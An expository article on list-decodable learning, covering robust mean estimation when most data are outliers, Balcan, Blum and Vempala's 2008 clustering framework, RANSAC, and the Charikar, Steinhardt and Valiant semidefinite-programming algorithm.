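# List-Decodable Learning: Estimation When Only a Minority of the Data Is Clean

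## Estimating an average when most of the data may be false

List-decodable learning is a branch of robust statistics, the study of estimation from data that contain errors of an unknown kind. It deals with datasets in which fewer than half of the examples are genuine and the rest cannot be trusted. An algorithm returns a short list of answers instead of one, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced such guarantees for clustering in 2008, and since 2016 researchers have extended them to averages, mixtures of distributions and linear regression.

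*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out that a majority of respondents in crowdsourced datasets may be unreliable or malicious. Most of the data can also be false without any malice. For example, if an analyst wants the average of one of ten equal groups in a population, nine tenths of the data are false for that purpose.

Throughout, the genuine examples are the *inliers*, all others are the *outliers*, and α (alpha) is the fraction of examples that are inliers.

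### The mean, the median and a minority of outliers

Each example is a point with d coordinates. A tissue sample with 10,000 gene measurements is a point in d = 10,000 dimensions. The mean μ of a distribution is its average point. On a line, the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. In d dimensions, the spread may differ by direction, so statisticians pick a direction v (a vector of length 1), project every point onto it and take the variance of the resulting numbers. This variance equals vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which is the same for every v. A distribution has *bounded covariance* if its variance is at most σ² in every direction. The standard example is the Gaussian N(μ, I), whose coordinates are independent and each follow a bell curve of variance 1, so its variance is 1 in every direction.

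The average of n clean samples from N(μ, I) in d dimensions lies about √(d/n) from μ, but a single outlier can move it far away. If 99 measurements are near 0 and one is 1,000,000, their average is about 10,000, while their median is still near 0.

The median works because outliers can move it only by outnumbering the inliers on one side. In the worst case, every outlier lies far to the right, and the median of the whole set has a fraction 1/(2α) of the inliers to its left. At α = 0.9 this fraction is 56%, which for a Gaussian puts the median 0.14 standard deviations from the mean. At α = 0.6 it is 83%, and the error grows to 0.97 standard deviations. At α = 1/2 it reaches 100%, and the error is unbounded. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that while outliers are a small minority, the median's error is proportional to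 their share, which is the best any estimator can do.

### Why one answer cannot be enough

Any method that returns a single estimate can fail when half the data is false, not just the median. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant explain in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) that the false half may have the same distribution as the true half, except for a large shift of its mean. In the University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025), the example draws half the points from N(μ, I) and half from N(−μ, I). Any single estimate is at least ‖μ‖ from one of the two means, and an adversary can make ‖μ‖ as large as it likes.

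Suppose the genuine fraction of the data is α = 1/4, and the data form four equal clusters, very far apart. Any one of the clusters could be genuine and the other three invented. The algorithm receives the same points in all four cases, so it cannot tell which cluster is genuine, and a list of three estimates must have none near the average of at least one cluster. More data would not help, since even exact knowledge of the distribution of the whole dataset would not rule out any of the four cases. The same construction works for any α, so the list needs at least 1/α entries (rounded down if 1/α is not a whole number).

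Charikar and colleagues asked whether such symmetries might be the only real obstacle. Their intuition was that outliers resembling the inliers can bias an estimate only a little, while outliers that bias it a lot must look different, so an algorithm can separate them into their own cluster.

The idea of answering with a list is much older and comes from coding theory, the study of how to send messages over unreliable lines. In *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*, Elias (1957) let the receiver name L candidate messages and counted the transmission as a success if the true one was among them. In his worked example, there are four possible messages. The sender chooses message 2, whose codeword is 011, and the line flips the middle digit. The receiver gets 001 and lists messages 1, 2 and 3, which counts as a success because message 2 is on the list. Elias's line flips digits at random, which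 is a much milder assumption than arbitrary corruption, but a list also helps against worst-case errors. As Rudra, Guruswami and Nelson (2006) explain in *List Decoding*, a received word may be equally far from two valid codewords, so no rule for choosing one is safe, but a list can include both. The two clusters at α = 1/2 present the same ambiguity in estimation.

### The definition, and what the adversary may do

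Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is within error ε. For the mean, this requires a list μ₁, …, μₘ in which, with high probability, at least one entry is within distance ε of μ. The limit on m matters because a fine grid over the whole region of interest would contain a point close to any mean without providing any information about where μ is. The list is therefore usually required to have about 1/α entries, or at most a polynomial in 1/α, regardless of the dataset's size or dimension.

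"Arbitrary" outliers need a definition as well. Theorists describe the worst case as the work of an adversary, and its powers vary between papers:

- Under *additive contamination*, nature draws the inliers and the adversary adds false points, which may depend on the inliers it has seen. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, call the result an α-pure set: a dataset in which a fraction α are independent samples from the distribution of interest.
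- Under *strong contamination*, the adversary inspects a fully clean sample, deletes points of its choice and puts others in their place. With α = 0.1, it could decide which tenth of the clean sample survives.

The adversary in Huber's older model is weaker than in either additive or strong contamination, because it fixes a distribution for the outliers without seeing the inliers. The difference between additive and strong contamination matters little when outliers are rare but a good deal when they are the majority, as even the one-dimensional case shows.

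### One dimension: counting points in windows

On a line, list-decodable estimation of a mean is easy. Suppose the inliers have variance at most σ². By Chebyshev's inequality, at least three quarters of such a distribution lies within 2σ of its mean. In a large enough sample, then, at least half of the inliers fall between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ. This interval has length 4σ and holds at least a fraction α/2 of all n points, whatever the outliers are. The algorithm looks for intervals that could be this one:

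1. Find a window of length 4σ that contains at least αn/2 of the remaining points.
2. Report its midpoint and remove the points inside it.
3. Repeat until no such window is left.

Every round removes at least αn/2 points, so there can be at most 2/α rounds. For example, if 100 of 1,000 points are inliers (α = 0.1), a window qualifies if it holds at least 50 points, and the list has at most 20 entries. The removal in step 2 keeps the list short, since otherwise shifting a crowded window slightly would add another entry.

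At least one of the midpoints must be close to μ. The interval around μ contains at least αn/2 points at the start and fewer than αn/2 when the algorithm stops, so the algorithm must have removed some of them with a reported window. That window overlaps the interval, so its midpoint is at most 2σ + 2σ = 4σ from μ.

Under additive contamination, the list grows as α shrinks, but this error does not. A strong adversary with α = 0.1, however, can keep only the largest tenth of a Gaussian sample, whose average lies about 1.75σ above μ. For a general distribution with variance σ², it can shift the average further, because up to a fraction α of the distribution may lie at distance σ/√α from the mean, and the adversary can keep only those points. Widening the windows by a factor of about 1/√α restores the guarantee but increases the error by the same factor.

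### Many dimensions: nothing lies near the mean

Running the window algorithm on each coordinate separately scales poorly with the dimension d. When outliers are a minority, the medians of the coordinates can be combined into a single point. But with a majority of outliers, each coordinate has a list of up to 20 candidates, and the lists don't show which candidates belong together. This leaves up to 20^d combinations, and even the best may be off by 4σ in every coordinate, or 4σ√d in total.

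Counting points in d-dimensional boxes also fails because, when d is large, almost no inliers lie near the true mean. The squared distance of a Gaussian sample from its mean is a sum of d terms that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √d. For d = 10,000, nearly every sample lies between 98 and 102 units from the mean. A box that extends 2 units from the mean in each coordinate contains about 95% of the inliers in one dimension, but in 10,000 dimensions the chance that a given inlier falls inside it is about 1 in 10^202.

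The same geometry makes outliers hard to detect. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* describes a rule that discards every point more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median. This removes extreme outliers and almost no inliers, but an outlier at distance √d looks as ordinary as any genuine sample. If √d is 100 and a tenth of the data sit at that distance from μ in one common direction, they shift the average by 10. Diakonikolas and Kane show that even when the inliers are a large majority, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) can both have errors that grow with √d. The Tukey median, which takes every direction into account at once, avoids this growth, but computing it is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

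A crude method that works at any α is to return a few data points chosen at random. At α = 0.1, 44 random draws include an inlier with probability 99%. According to the University of Washington notes, simple postprocessing cuts such a list to 2/α entries while the squared error stays of order d. But in 10,000 dimensions, even an inlier is a poor estimate of the mean, at a distance of about 100. Diakonikolas and Kane give the best possible error for lists of polynomial length as proportional to α^(-1/2) for distributions with covariance bounded by the identity, and to √log(1/α) for spherical Gaussians. For α = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, these are about 3.2 and 1.5, regardless of d. Guessing is therefore good enough while d is no larger than about 1/α, or ten dimensions in this example, but its error is far too large for the high-dimensional datasets that make the problem interesting.

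### RANSAC: hoping for a clean subset

The average of several inliers is a better estimate than a single inlier. RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, draws small subsets of the data in the hope that one of them is entirely clean. Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles of SRI International introduced it in 1981 in *Random sample consensus*, and it became a standard tool in computer vision. *A RANSAC-Based Approach to Model Fitting and Its Application to Finding Cylinders*, also by Bolles and Fischler, illustrates the method by fitting a circle to points. The program picks three points, the fewest that determine a circle, draws the circle through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. If there are enough, it refits the circle to all of these points; otherwise it tries another three.

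Counting the points near a candidate circle works as a test because stray points seldom lie near the same circle by accident. The test is unreliable against arbitrary outliers, since an adversary who controls 90% of the data can plant a false circle with more support than the true one. Keeping every well-supported candidate, instead of only the best one, would solve this problem but would not reduce the computation required.

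A subset of m points is entirely clean with probability about α^m, so succeeding with probability p takes log(1 − p)/log(1 − α^m) draws, or roughly a constant times (1/α)^m. According to a table in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), when 30% of the points are inliers, fitting a line, which takes two points, needs 49 draws. Fitting the fundamental matrix, which relates two photographs of the same scene and takes eight points, needs 70,188. Fitting a d-dimensional subspace takes d points, so each draw succeeds with probability of order α^d (*Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, 2019). Hardt and Moitra observed in *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2012) that RANSAC needs exponentially many draws to find a subspace with half the dimensions of the surrounding space, even when three quarters of the points are clean.

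The average of m inliers from N(μ, I) lies about √(d/m) from μ. An error of about 1 therefore requires a subset of m = d inliers, and finding one by random sampling takes about (1/α)^d draws. In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, even an error of 3.2 requires a subset of 1,000 inliers, which takes about 10^1000 draws to find.

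## 2008: clustering with a short list of answers

In 2008, Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought lists of answers into machine learning with *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*, a paper about clustering rather than false data. They asked what an algorithm needs to know about a set of objects to divide them into the right groups. They found that even strong assumptions can leave several very different groupings possible, and proposed that the algorithm return a short list of groupings, at least one of which is nearly right. The full proofs are in a longer version, *Clustering via Similarity Functions*.

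### Target clusters and similarity

Clustering algorithms usually minimize an objective function. In k-means, this is the total squared distance from each point to the nearest of k centers. But someone who sorts documents by topic wants each document grouped under the right topic, whether or not that minimizes the distances. In the 2009 essay *Thoughts on clustering*, Blum points out that one user may want to group photographs by who is in them and another by facial expression. An algorithm that minimizes distances between the photographs gives both users the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

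Mixture models, which treat each cluster as samples from a distribution such as a Gaussian, do have a correct answer. But they generally assume that each cluster is fairly uniform. If a user wants all sports documents in one cluster, that cluster may violate the assumption, because documents on tennis and soccer form separate groups.

The 2008 framework makes neither assumption. An unknown *target clustering* divides n objects into k clusters. The algorithm's only information about the objects is a *similarity function* K, which assigns each pair a number between −1 and 1. K may come from any heuristic, such as the overlap between two documents' vocabularies, and the objects need not be points in space. An arbitrary K would be useless, so the user also supplies a *property*, a condition that K and the target clustering are supposed to satisfy together.

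The error of a clustering is the fraction of objects in the wrong cluster, after matching its clusters to the target clusters in the way that makes this fraction smallest. Suppose the target is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the algorithm returns {4, 5} as its first cluster and {1, 2, 3, 6} as its second. The order of the clusters does not matter, so only object 6 is misplaced and the error is 1/6.

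Clustering is trivial if the similarity function K is positive for every pair in the same cluster and negative for every other pair, because the algorithm can read the clusters directly from K. The interesting properties of K are weaker than this one.

### Tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI

One such property is *strict separation*, which requires every object to be more similar to every member of its own cluster than to any object outside it. This is still a strong condition, but it no longer guarantees one similarity cutoff that works for all pairs.

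To show what goes wrong, Balcan and colleagues use a collection of documents on four topics: tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents on the same topic have similarity 1. A tennis document and a soccer document have similarity 1/2, as do one on theoretical computer science and one on AI. A sports document and a computing document have similarity 0.

Four clusterings satisfy strict separation here, and the user may want any of them. One has two clusters (sports and computing), one has four (the individual topics), and two have three. A user who asks for three clusters may want sports as one cluster and the two computing topics as separate clusters, or the reverse. If the topics are equally large, these two clusterings disagree on half of the documents under the best renaming of the clusters, so any single answer has an error of at least 1/4 with respect to one of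 them. More data would not help, as with the equal clusters of points at α = 1/4.

The conference paper relates this to an earlier impossibility theorem by Jon Kleinberg. Balcan and colleagues interpret the theorem as effectively ruling out a single correct answer for a broad class of properties that, like strict separation, do not depend on the scale of the similarities.

### Lists, trees and clustering complexity

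In the *list model*, the algorithm returns several clusterings, at least one of which must have error at most ε. The length of the list may depend on k and ε but not on n. A user or a later test then picks the best entry. Balcan and colleagues took the idea from Elias's list decoding.

In the *tree model*, the algorithm returns a hierarchy of clusters whose root is the whole dataset. The children of each node partition that node's objects. A *pruning* is a set of nodes, possibly at different depths, that together contain every object exactly once. The algorithm succeeds if some pruning has error at most ε. For the documents, the tree first splits sports from computing, then each of these into its two topics. All four clusterings are prunings of this tree. Users can start with broad clusters and split only the ones they find too broad.

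A tree has at most 4^k prunings into k clusters, so an algorithm that succeeds in the tree model also gives a list of at most 4^k clusterings. Success in the list model does not imply success in the tree model, and average attraction is a counterexample discussed below.

Under strict separation, an old method, *single linkage*, produces a correct tree if K is symmetric. It starts with every object in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the most similar pair of objects. If one of the merging clusters is only part of a target cluster, the outside object most similar to it must belong to the rest of that target cluster, so the merge stays inside the target cluster. By induction, every cluster in the tree is either part of a target cluster or a union of whole target clusters, so the target is a pruning of the tree.

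Single linkage also works under the weaker condition that, for any part of a target cluster, the most similar object outside that part belongs to the same cluster. Balcan and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Blum illustrates it with equally spaced points on a line, with one point missing. Single linkage finds the two runs of points on either side of the gap, even though the two ends of a run are much farther apart than the two points next to the gap.

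To compare properties, Balcan and colleagues define the *clustering complexity* of a property. It is the length, for the worst possible K, of the shortest list such that every k-clustering consistent with the property is within error ε of some entry. It measures how much the property narrows down the target, regardless of computing time.

For strict separation, the required list length is exponential in k. Suppose k equal groups of objects are arranged in pairs, with the same similarities as for the four topics. Each pair can be merged or left apart, which gives 2^(k/2) clusterings, any two of which differ on at least n/k objects. When ε is below 1/(2k), no list entry can be within ε of two of them, so each needs its own entry. With 20 groups, the list needs at least 1,024 entries, while one tree contains all of these clusterings.

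A short list may also exist without any efficient way to find it. Suppose the property is that the target is the unique division into two clusters with the least total similarity between them. K then determines the target, so the clustering complexity is 1. Yet Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some fixed ε, it is NP-hard to find even a polynomially long list with one good entry.

### Average attraction and the sampling algorithm

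Strict separation constrains every pair of similarities involving an object, so a few misleading values can violate it. *Average attraction* is a much weaker condition. It requires only that, for all but a fraction ν of the objects, an object's average similarity to its own cluster exceeds its average similarity to any other cluster by at least γ.

This property is too weak for the tree model. Suppose the data form three equal groups, with similarity 1 inside each group and 0 between groups. Merging any two groups gives a clustering that satisfies average attraction with γ = 1/2, because every object has average similarity at least 1/2 to its own cluster and 0 to the other. A list can include all three such clusterings, but no tree can contain all three merged clusters, because any two of them overlap without either containing the other.

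If the algorithm had a small sample from each target cluster, it could assign every object to the sample with the highest average similarity. It has no such samples, so it guesses them, much as RANSAC guesses a clean subset:

1. Draw k sets of s random objects each from the whole dataset.
2. Assign every object to the set to which it is most similar on average, and add the resulting clustering to the list. Do this with only the first set, then with the first two, and so on up to all k.
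3. Repeat the procedure N times with new random sets.

Step 2 tries different numbers of sets because some target clusters may be too small to sample. The list has at most kN entries.

Theorem 4.1 of the full version sets s = (4/γ²) ln(8k/(εδ)) and N = (2k/ε)^(ks) ln(1/δ). With these values, the list contains a clustering with error at most ν + ε with probability 1 − δ. The proof must show that some round draws clean samples and that clean samples are enough to achieve this error.

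A target cluster is big if it contains at least a fraction ε/(2k) of the objects. The small clusters together contain at most a fraction ε/2, so the algorithm can get all of them wrong and stay within its error limit. A random object falls in a given big cluster with probability at least ε/(2k). The probability that all s objects of the first set come from the first big cluster, all objects of the second set from the second, and so on, is therefore at least (ε/(2k))^(ks). N is ln(1/δ) divided by this lower bound, which makes it unlikely that every round fails.

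In a round that succeeds, an object's average similarity to each set is very likely to be within γ/2 of its average similarity to the corresponding cluster. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average. The true averages differ by at least γ, so the object's own cluster still has the highest score. The sample size s is large enough that the probability of a mistake is at most εδ/4 for each object that satisfies the property. The expected fraction of such mistakes is therefore at most εδ/4, and by Markov's inequality the actual fraction exceeds ε/2 with probability at most δ/2. Adding the exceptional objects (ν), the small clusters (ε/2) and the sampling mistakes (ε/2) gives a total error of at most ν + ε.

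Neither s nor N depends on n. The samples also define a rule for assigning new objects, so the same list works for a much larger collection when the dataset is a random sample of that collection.

The constants are very large. For two clusters (k = 2), with γ = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.1, s = 16 × ln 1,600, or about 118 objects per set, and N = 40^236 × ln 10, or about 4 × 10^378 rounds. A dataset of 1,000 documents has only about 5 × 10^300 divisions into two clusters, so listing them all would produce a shorter list. Much of the excess comes from allowing for clusters as small as one fortieth of the dataset. But even if each cluster contained exactly half the objects, the algorithm would need on the order of 10^71 rounds.

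These figures use the printed formula, which is sufficient when similarities lie between 0 and 1. For the full range from −1 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires sets twice as large, and the number of rounds rises to about 10^757.

### How long the list has to be

A better algorithm could not avoid long lists altogether. Theorem 4.3 gives a lower bound of order k^(k/(8γ)) on the clustering complexity of average attraction, for ε up to 1/4. The proof divides the objects into k/γ equal groups, with similarity 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, and puts each group into one of the k clusters at random. Two clusterings made in this way rarely agree on many groups, even after renaming, so there are about k^(k/(8γ)) of them that all differ from one another on at least half of the objects. At the same time, few clusters receive many more than the expected 1/γ groups, so every object remains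 noticeably more similar to its own cluster than to the others. (The proof actually yields an advantage of γ/2 instead of γ, which changes only the constant in the exponent.)

The theorem applies only when k exceeds (2e)^4, or about 874, and γ is at most 1/(3 ln 2k). For small k, the conference version gives a different bound. With two clusters and ε below γ/2, that bound is 2^(1/γ)/2, which is 524,288 entries at γ = 0.05.

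The upper and lower bounds on the list's length are far apart. For two clusters, the sampling algorithm's list grows roughly like 2 to the power (1/γ²) ln(1/ε), while the lower bound grows like 2 to the power of a multiple of 1/γ. Balcan and colleagues left the gap as an open question. In the worked example with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the three groups described above prove that a list needs at least three entries, but the algorithm's guarantee is for a list of about 10^378 entries.

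Short lists become impossible under a condition slightly weaker than average attraction. Suppose we require only that the average similarity within each cluster exceed the average similarity between clusters by γ, with no condition on individual objects. Let A and B be two halves of the dataset, with similarity 1 inside each half and 0 between them. Suppose the first cluster contains 75% of A and 25% of B, and the second contains the rest. The average similarity is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8 within each cluster and 2 × (3/4) × (1/4) = 3/8 between clusters, so the condition holds with γ = 1/4.

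But the first cluster could be any 75% of A together with any 25% of B. With only 80 objects, there are about 7 × 10^17 such clusterings. Two random ones differ on 3/8 of the objects on average, and the chance that they differ on 1/4 or less shrinks exponentially with n. A list that contains a clustering within error 1/8 of each of them must therefore be exponentially long in n. Average attraction rules out these clusterings because the minority in each cluster is more similar to the other cluster. For example, an object of A in the second cluster has average similarity 1/4 to its own cluster and 3/4 to the other.

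Balcan and colleagues also studied conditions between strict separation and average attraction. One requires that any sufficiently large part of a target cluster be more similar on average, by a margin γ, to the rest of its cluster than to any part of another cluster. For this condition, they treat the sampling algorithm's output as a list of candidate clusters instead of complete clusterings. When two candidates overlap but neither roughly contains the other, the algorithm computes the average similarity of the overlap to the rest of each candidate and discards the candidate with the lower value. This test keeps good approximations of the target clusters. After removing near-duplicates, the algorithm arranges the remaining candidates in a tree of size proportional to k/ε. The tree is much easier to use than the original list, but the algorithm still has to generate that list first.

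### Arbitrary bad points

The part of the 2008 paper closest to today's list-decodable learning is its treatment of *ν-strict separation*, in which strict separation holds among all the objects except at most νn bad ones. The bad objects may have any similarities to each other and to the good ones.

One bad object can make single linkage fail. If the bad object has similarity 1 to every other object and all other similarities are below 1, the algorithm attaches the good objects to it one at a time, regardless of their clusters.

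The algorithm of Balcan and colleagues instead starts by forming candidate clusters. For each object x and each size t from 4νn to n, it groups the t objects most similar to x. This gives at most n² candidates, which include every target cluster, apart from bad objects. The algorithm then resolves conflicts between candidates that overlap without one containing the other. If each candidate has more than 2νn objects that the other lacks, every object in the overlap joins the side to which its median similarity is higher. Most objects on each side are good, so the bad ones cannot push the median outside the range of the good objects' similarities. When the candidates differ by less, the algorithm compares similarity to the (νn + 1)st most similar object on each side, since at most νn objects can be bad.

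The result is a tree with a pruning whose error is at most ν, provided that every target cluster has more than 5νn objects. The smallest of k clusters has at most n/k objects, so ν must be below 1/(5k). With two clusters, fewer than 10% of the objects can be bad, and with ten clusters, fewer than 2%.

Some familiar assumptions imply ν-strict separation. One concerns the k-median objective, which is the sum of distances from each object to its cluster's center. Suppose every clustering whose objective value is at most twice the minimum has error at most ε. Balcan and colleagues prove that strict separation then holds for all but a fraction 4ε of the objects, with negative distance as the similarity. Otherwise, moving some objects to other clusters would at most double the objective value but create an error greater than ε.

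Balcan, Liang and Gupta (2014), in *Robust Hierarchical Clustering*, say that the 2008 algorithm requires a great deal of computation, with a running time that is a large unspecified polynomial. Their replacement links objects that share most of their nearest neighbors and uses medians to decide which groups to merge. It runs in time of order n^(ω+1), where n^ω is the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices. It also allows good objects to have some wrong neighbors. But each cluster must still contain more than six times as many objects as there are bad ones, so fewer than 1/(6k) of the objects can be bad.

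### What later work owes to the 2008 paper

Charikar and colleagues credit the 2008 paper with introducing list-decodable learning, and Chen and colleagues still cite that paper and theirs together as the source of the setting. Both papers use the same standard of success, which Charikar and colleagues extended from clusterings to any learning, estimation or optimization problem.

Their setting differs from that of the 2008 paper, which needs a list because K does not determine which clustering the user wants, not because most of the data are false. All but a few bad objects belong to some target cluster and satisfy the property. The 2008 paper also does not estimate means or other parameters, and its algorithms do not use coordinates.

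Charikar and colleagues name two limitations of the earlier results. The tolerable fraction of adversarial data is only of order 1/k, whereas they wanted to allow a majority. The bounds are also not useful in high dimension, because the list has k^(O(k/γ²)) entries and γ typically shrinks like 1/√d.

Two spherical Gaussian clusters show why γ is so small. In d = 10,000 dimensions, two points from the same cluster are about √(2d) = 141.421 apart. If the cluster means are 2 units apart, two points from different clusters are about √(2d + 4) = 141.435 apart. The difference is 0.014, while the distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair. A similarity function based on these distances therefore has γ on the order of 0.01. With k, ε and δ as before, the sampling algorithm would need sets of about 295,000 points and more than 10^945,000 rounds. Like RANSAC, it relies on drawing samples that happen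 to be entirely clean, so its running time is exponential in d. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm instead solves an optimization problem and removes outliers.

The later lists are also shorter because each entry describes only one cluster. A clustering describes all k clusters at once, so the options for each independent choice multiply. In the example with 20 groups, ten such choices gave 1,024 clusterings, but these contain only 30 different clusters: the 20 groups and the 10 merged pairs. In list-decodable mean estimation, an entry describes the inliers, and all other points count as outliers. A list of about 1/α means can therefore be enough, even when the number of possible clusterings is exponential in 1/α.

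Later research on clustering also built on the 2008 work. Balcan, Röglin and Teng (2009), in *Agnostic Clustering*, gave algorithms that return a short list containing a close match for every clustering consistent with their assumption, and proved upper and lower bounds on the list's length. *Incremental Clustering* (2014) applied the idea of a target clustering to algorithms that receive objects one at a time. It allows extra clusters instead of a list. Under one of its criteria, an algorithm succeeds if each cluster it finds lies inside a single target cluster, even if a target cluster is split into several pieces.

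## 2016–2017: the first efficient algorithm for untrusted data

In high dimension, RANSAC and the 2008 sampling algorithm both need exponentially many attempts to draw a clean sample. In 2016, Charikar and colleagues published an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of examples and the dimension. To estimate a mean, it requires only that the inliers have bounded covariance.

### Averages that survive deletion

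An inefficient method shows why the problem is solvable. A set of at least αn points is called stable if the average of every subset of at least α²n/2 of its points lies within ε of the average of the whole set. The method repeatedly picks a stable set that shares at most α²n/2 points with each set it has already picked, and stops when no such set is left. It can pick at most 2/α sets, because each contains at least αn of the n points and they overlap so little.

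If the inliers are stable, they share at least α²n/2 points with one of the chosen sets, since otherwise the method could have chosen the inliers too. The average of the shared points is within ε of both the inliers' average and the chosen set's, so the list contains an average within 2ε of the inliers'. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) built a general theory on this stability condition in *Resilience*.

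Checking stability directly requires examining exponentially many subsets. Bounded variance is much easier to check, and it implies stability. If a set has variance at most σ² in every direction, the average of any fraction q of its points lies within σ/√q of the overall average. Here the smallest subsets contain a fraction α/2 of the inliers, so ε = σ√(2/α). The efficient algorithm's error is also of order σ/√α, up to a logarithmic factor.

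### Loss functions and the spectral norm S

The algorithm works with loss functions instead of points. Example i has a convex loss f_i(w), which measures how badly a parameter w fits that example. The parameters lie within a distance r of the origin. Let f̄ be the expected loss over the inliers' distribution and w* the parameter that minimizes it. The aim is to find a w with small excess loss f̄(w) − f̄(w*). For mean estimation, f_i(w) = ½‖w − x_i‖², so w* is the mean μ and the excess loss is ½‖w − μ‖². Linear and logistic regression also fit this framework. The adversary sees the genuine loss functions before choosing the other (1 − α)n.

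The guarantee depends on the inliers through a single number, S. It is defined using a matrix with one column for each inlier, which is the gradient of that inlier's loss at w minus the gradient of f̄ at w. S is the largest singular value of this matrix divided by √(αn), maximized over w.

For mean estimation, the columns are the vectors μ − x_i, so S² is the inliers' largest variance around μ in any direction. With enough Gaussian samples, S is close to σ. In 10,000 dimensions, an inlier from N(μ, I) lies about 100 units from μ, but S is near 1 because the inliers deviate in different directions. Outliers cannot change S because it is defined using only the inliers.

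### One parameter per example, one ellipse for all

If all examples shared one parameter, a single outlier could move it anywhere. Charikar and colleagues therefore give each example its own parameter w_i. With no further restriction, each w_i would simply fit its own example perfectly, noise included, so the algorithm requires all of them to lie in a common ellipse and penalizes the ellipse's size. It solves

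minimize Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ tr(Y), subject to w_i w_iᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

The matrix Y describes an ellipse centered at the origin, and the constraint keeps w_i inside it. The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squared lengths of the ellipse's semi-axes. The weights c_i start at 1, and λ = √(8α)·nS/r. The optimization problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem solvable in polynomial time.

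In mean estimation, once the ellipse is fixed, the best w_i is the point of the ellipse closest to x_i. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has trace dr², which is 10,000r² when d is 10,000. An ellipse that reaches ten cluster centers at distance r needs a trace of at most 10r². The penalty therefore favors ellipses that are long in a few directions and thin in all others. Moving x_i to the closest point of such an ellipse removes most of its noise but keeps the information about which cluster it belongs to.

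Outliers can still stretch the ellipse, for example through a loss function with an enormous coefficient. The algorithm detects them by checking whether other examples' parameters would fit them too:

1. Solve the program to obtain parameters ŵ_i and an ellipse Ŷ.
2. If tr(Ŷ) ≤ 6r²/α, stop.
3. Otherwise, for each example i, find the weighted average w̃_i of all the fitted parameters that makes f_i smallest, giving no single parameter a weight above 2/(αn).
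4. Compute the misfit z_i = f_i(w̃_i) − f_i(ŵ_i), multiply c_i by 1 − z_i/z_max, and return to step 1. Here z_max is the largest misfit among examples that still have positive weight.

The cap in step 3 spreads each average over at least αn/2 parameters. An inlier passes the test easily because many other inliers have similar losses. An outlier also passes if it belongs to a cluster of at least αn/2 similar outliers, but there can be at most 2/α such clusters, and a small ellipse can contain them all.

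Suppose n = 1,000, α = 0.1, and each of the 900 outliers lies at distance r from the origin in its own direction. If r is so large that the program fits them all, the trace is about 900r², far above the limit of 60r². The average for an outlier can give that outlier's parameter a weight of at most 2%, so for nearly all outliers the average remains about 0.98r from the outlier. These outliers have large misfits and lose most of their weight.

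In the pseudocode of Charikar and colleagues, each pass of the loop sets the weight of the example with the largest misfit to zero, so the loop runs at most n times.

### Why at least half of the inliers' weight remains

In each round, the weight of example i falls by c_i z_i/z_max. The proof shows that as long as tr(Ŷ) exceeds 6r²/α, at most a fraction α/2 of the lost weight comes from inliers. Since inliers make up a fraction α of the data, they lose at most half as large a share of their starting weight as the data set as a whole. If 100 of 1,000 examples are inliers, for example, they account for at most 5% of the lost weight. The total loss can't exceed 1,000 units, so the inliers keep at least 50 of their 100 units.

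This fraction follows from a lower bound on the total misfit and an upper bound on the inliers' misfit. All the averages w̃_i fit into an ellipse of trace at most 2r²/α, because each is spread over at least αn/2 parameters of length at most r. Replacing every ŵ_i by w̃_i would therefore reduce the penalty by at least λ(tr(Ŷ) − 2r²/α). But the program's solution is optimal, so the replacement must raise the weighted loss by at least as much:

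Σ c_i z_i ≥ λ(tr(Ŷ) − 2r²/α).

The bound on overfitting explained below implies that the inliers' misfit is at most αnS(√tr(Ŷ) + r). With the chosen λ, if tr(Ŷ) exceeds 6r²/α, the total misfit is at least 2/α times the inliers' misfit.

### Optimization error and statistical error

When the loop stops, let ŵ_avg be the weighted average of the inliers' parameters. The main theorem says that

f̄(ŵ_avg) − f̄(w*) ≤ 18Sr/√α.

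The proof first bounds the optimization error, which is how much higher the inliers' losses are at the fitted parameters than at w*. It compares the solution with an alternative in which every inlier's parameter is w*, the outliers' parameters stay the same, and the ellipse grows from Ŷ to Ŷ + w*w*ᵀ so that it contains w*. The outliers' losses cancel, and the trace grows by ‖w*‖², which is at most r². Since the alternative cannot have a lower objective value, the inliers' weighted losses exceed those at w* by at most λr² in total, regardless of how extreme the outliers are.

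The statistical error comes from overfitting, since each inlier's parameter ŵ_i can fit that inlier's own noise. In mean estimation, the benefit of fitting the noise is the inner product of ŵ_i with x_i − μ. If the parameters can lie anywhere in a ball of radius r, this benefit could reach 100r for every inlier in 10,000 dimensions. If they lie inside the ellipse, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the inner product by (x_i − μ)ᵀŶ(x_i − μ). No direction has variance above S², so the average of this bound over the inliers is at most S² tr(Ŷ). The average benefit is therefore at most S√tr(Ŷ), which is about 7.7r when S = 1, α = 0.1 and the trace is at its limit of 60r².

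Since the trace is at most 6r²/α, the two errors add up to at most 9√α·nrS. Dividing this by the inliers' remaining weight, which is at least αn/2, gives the theorem.

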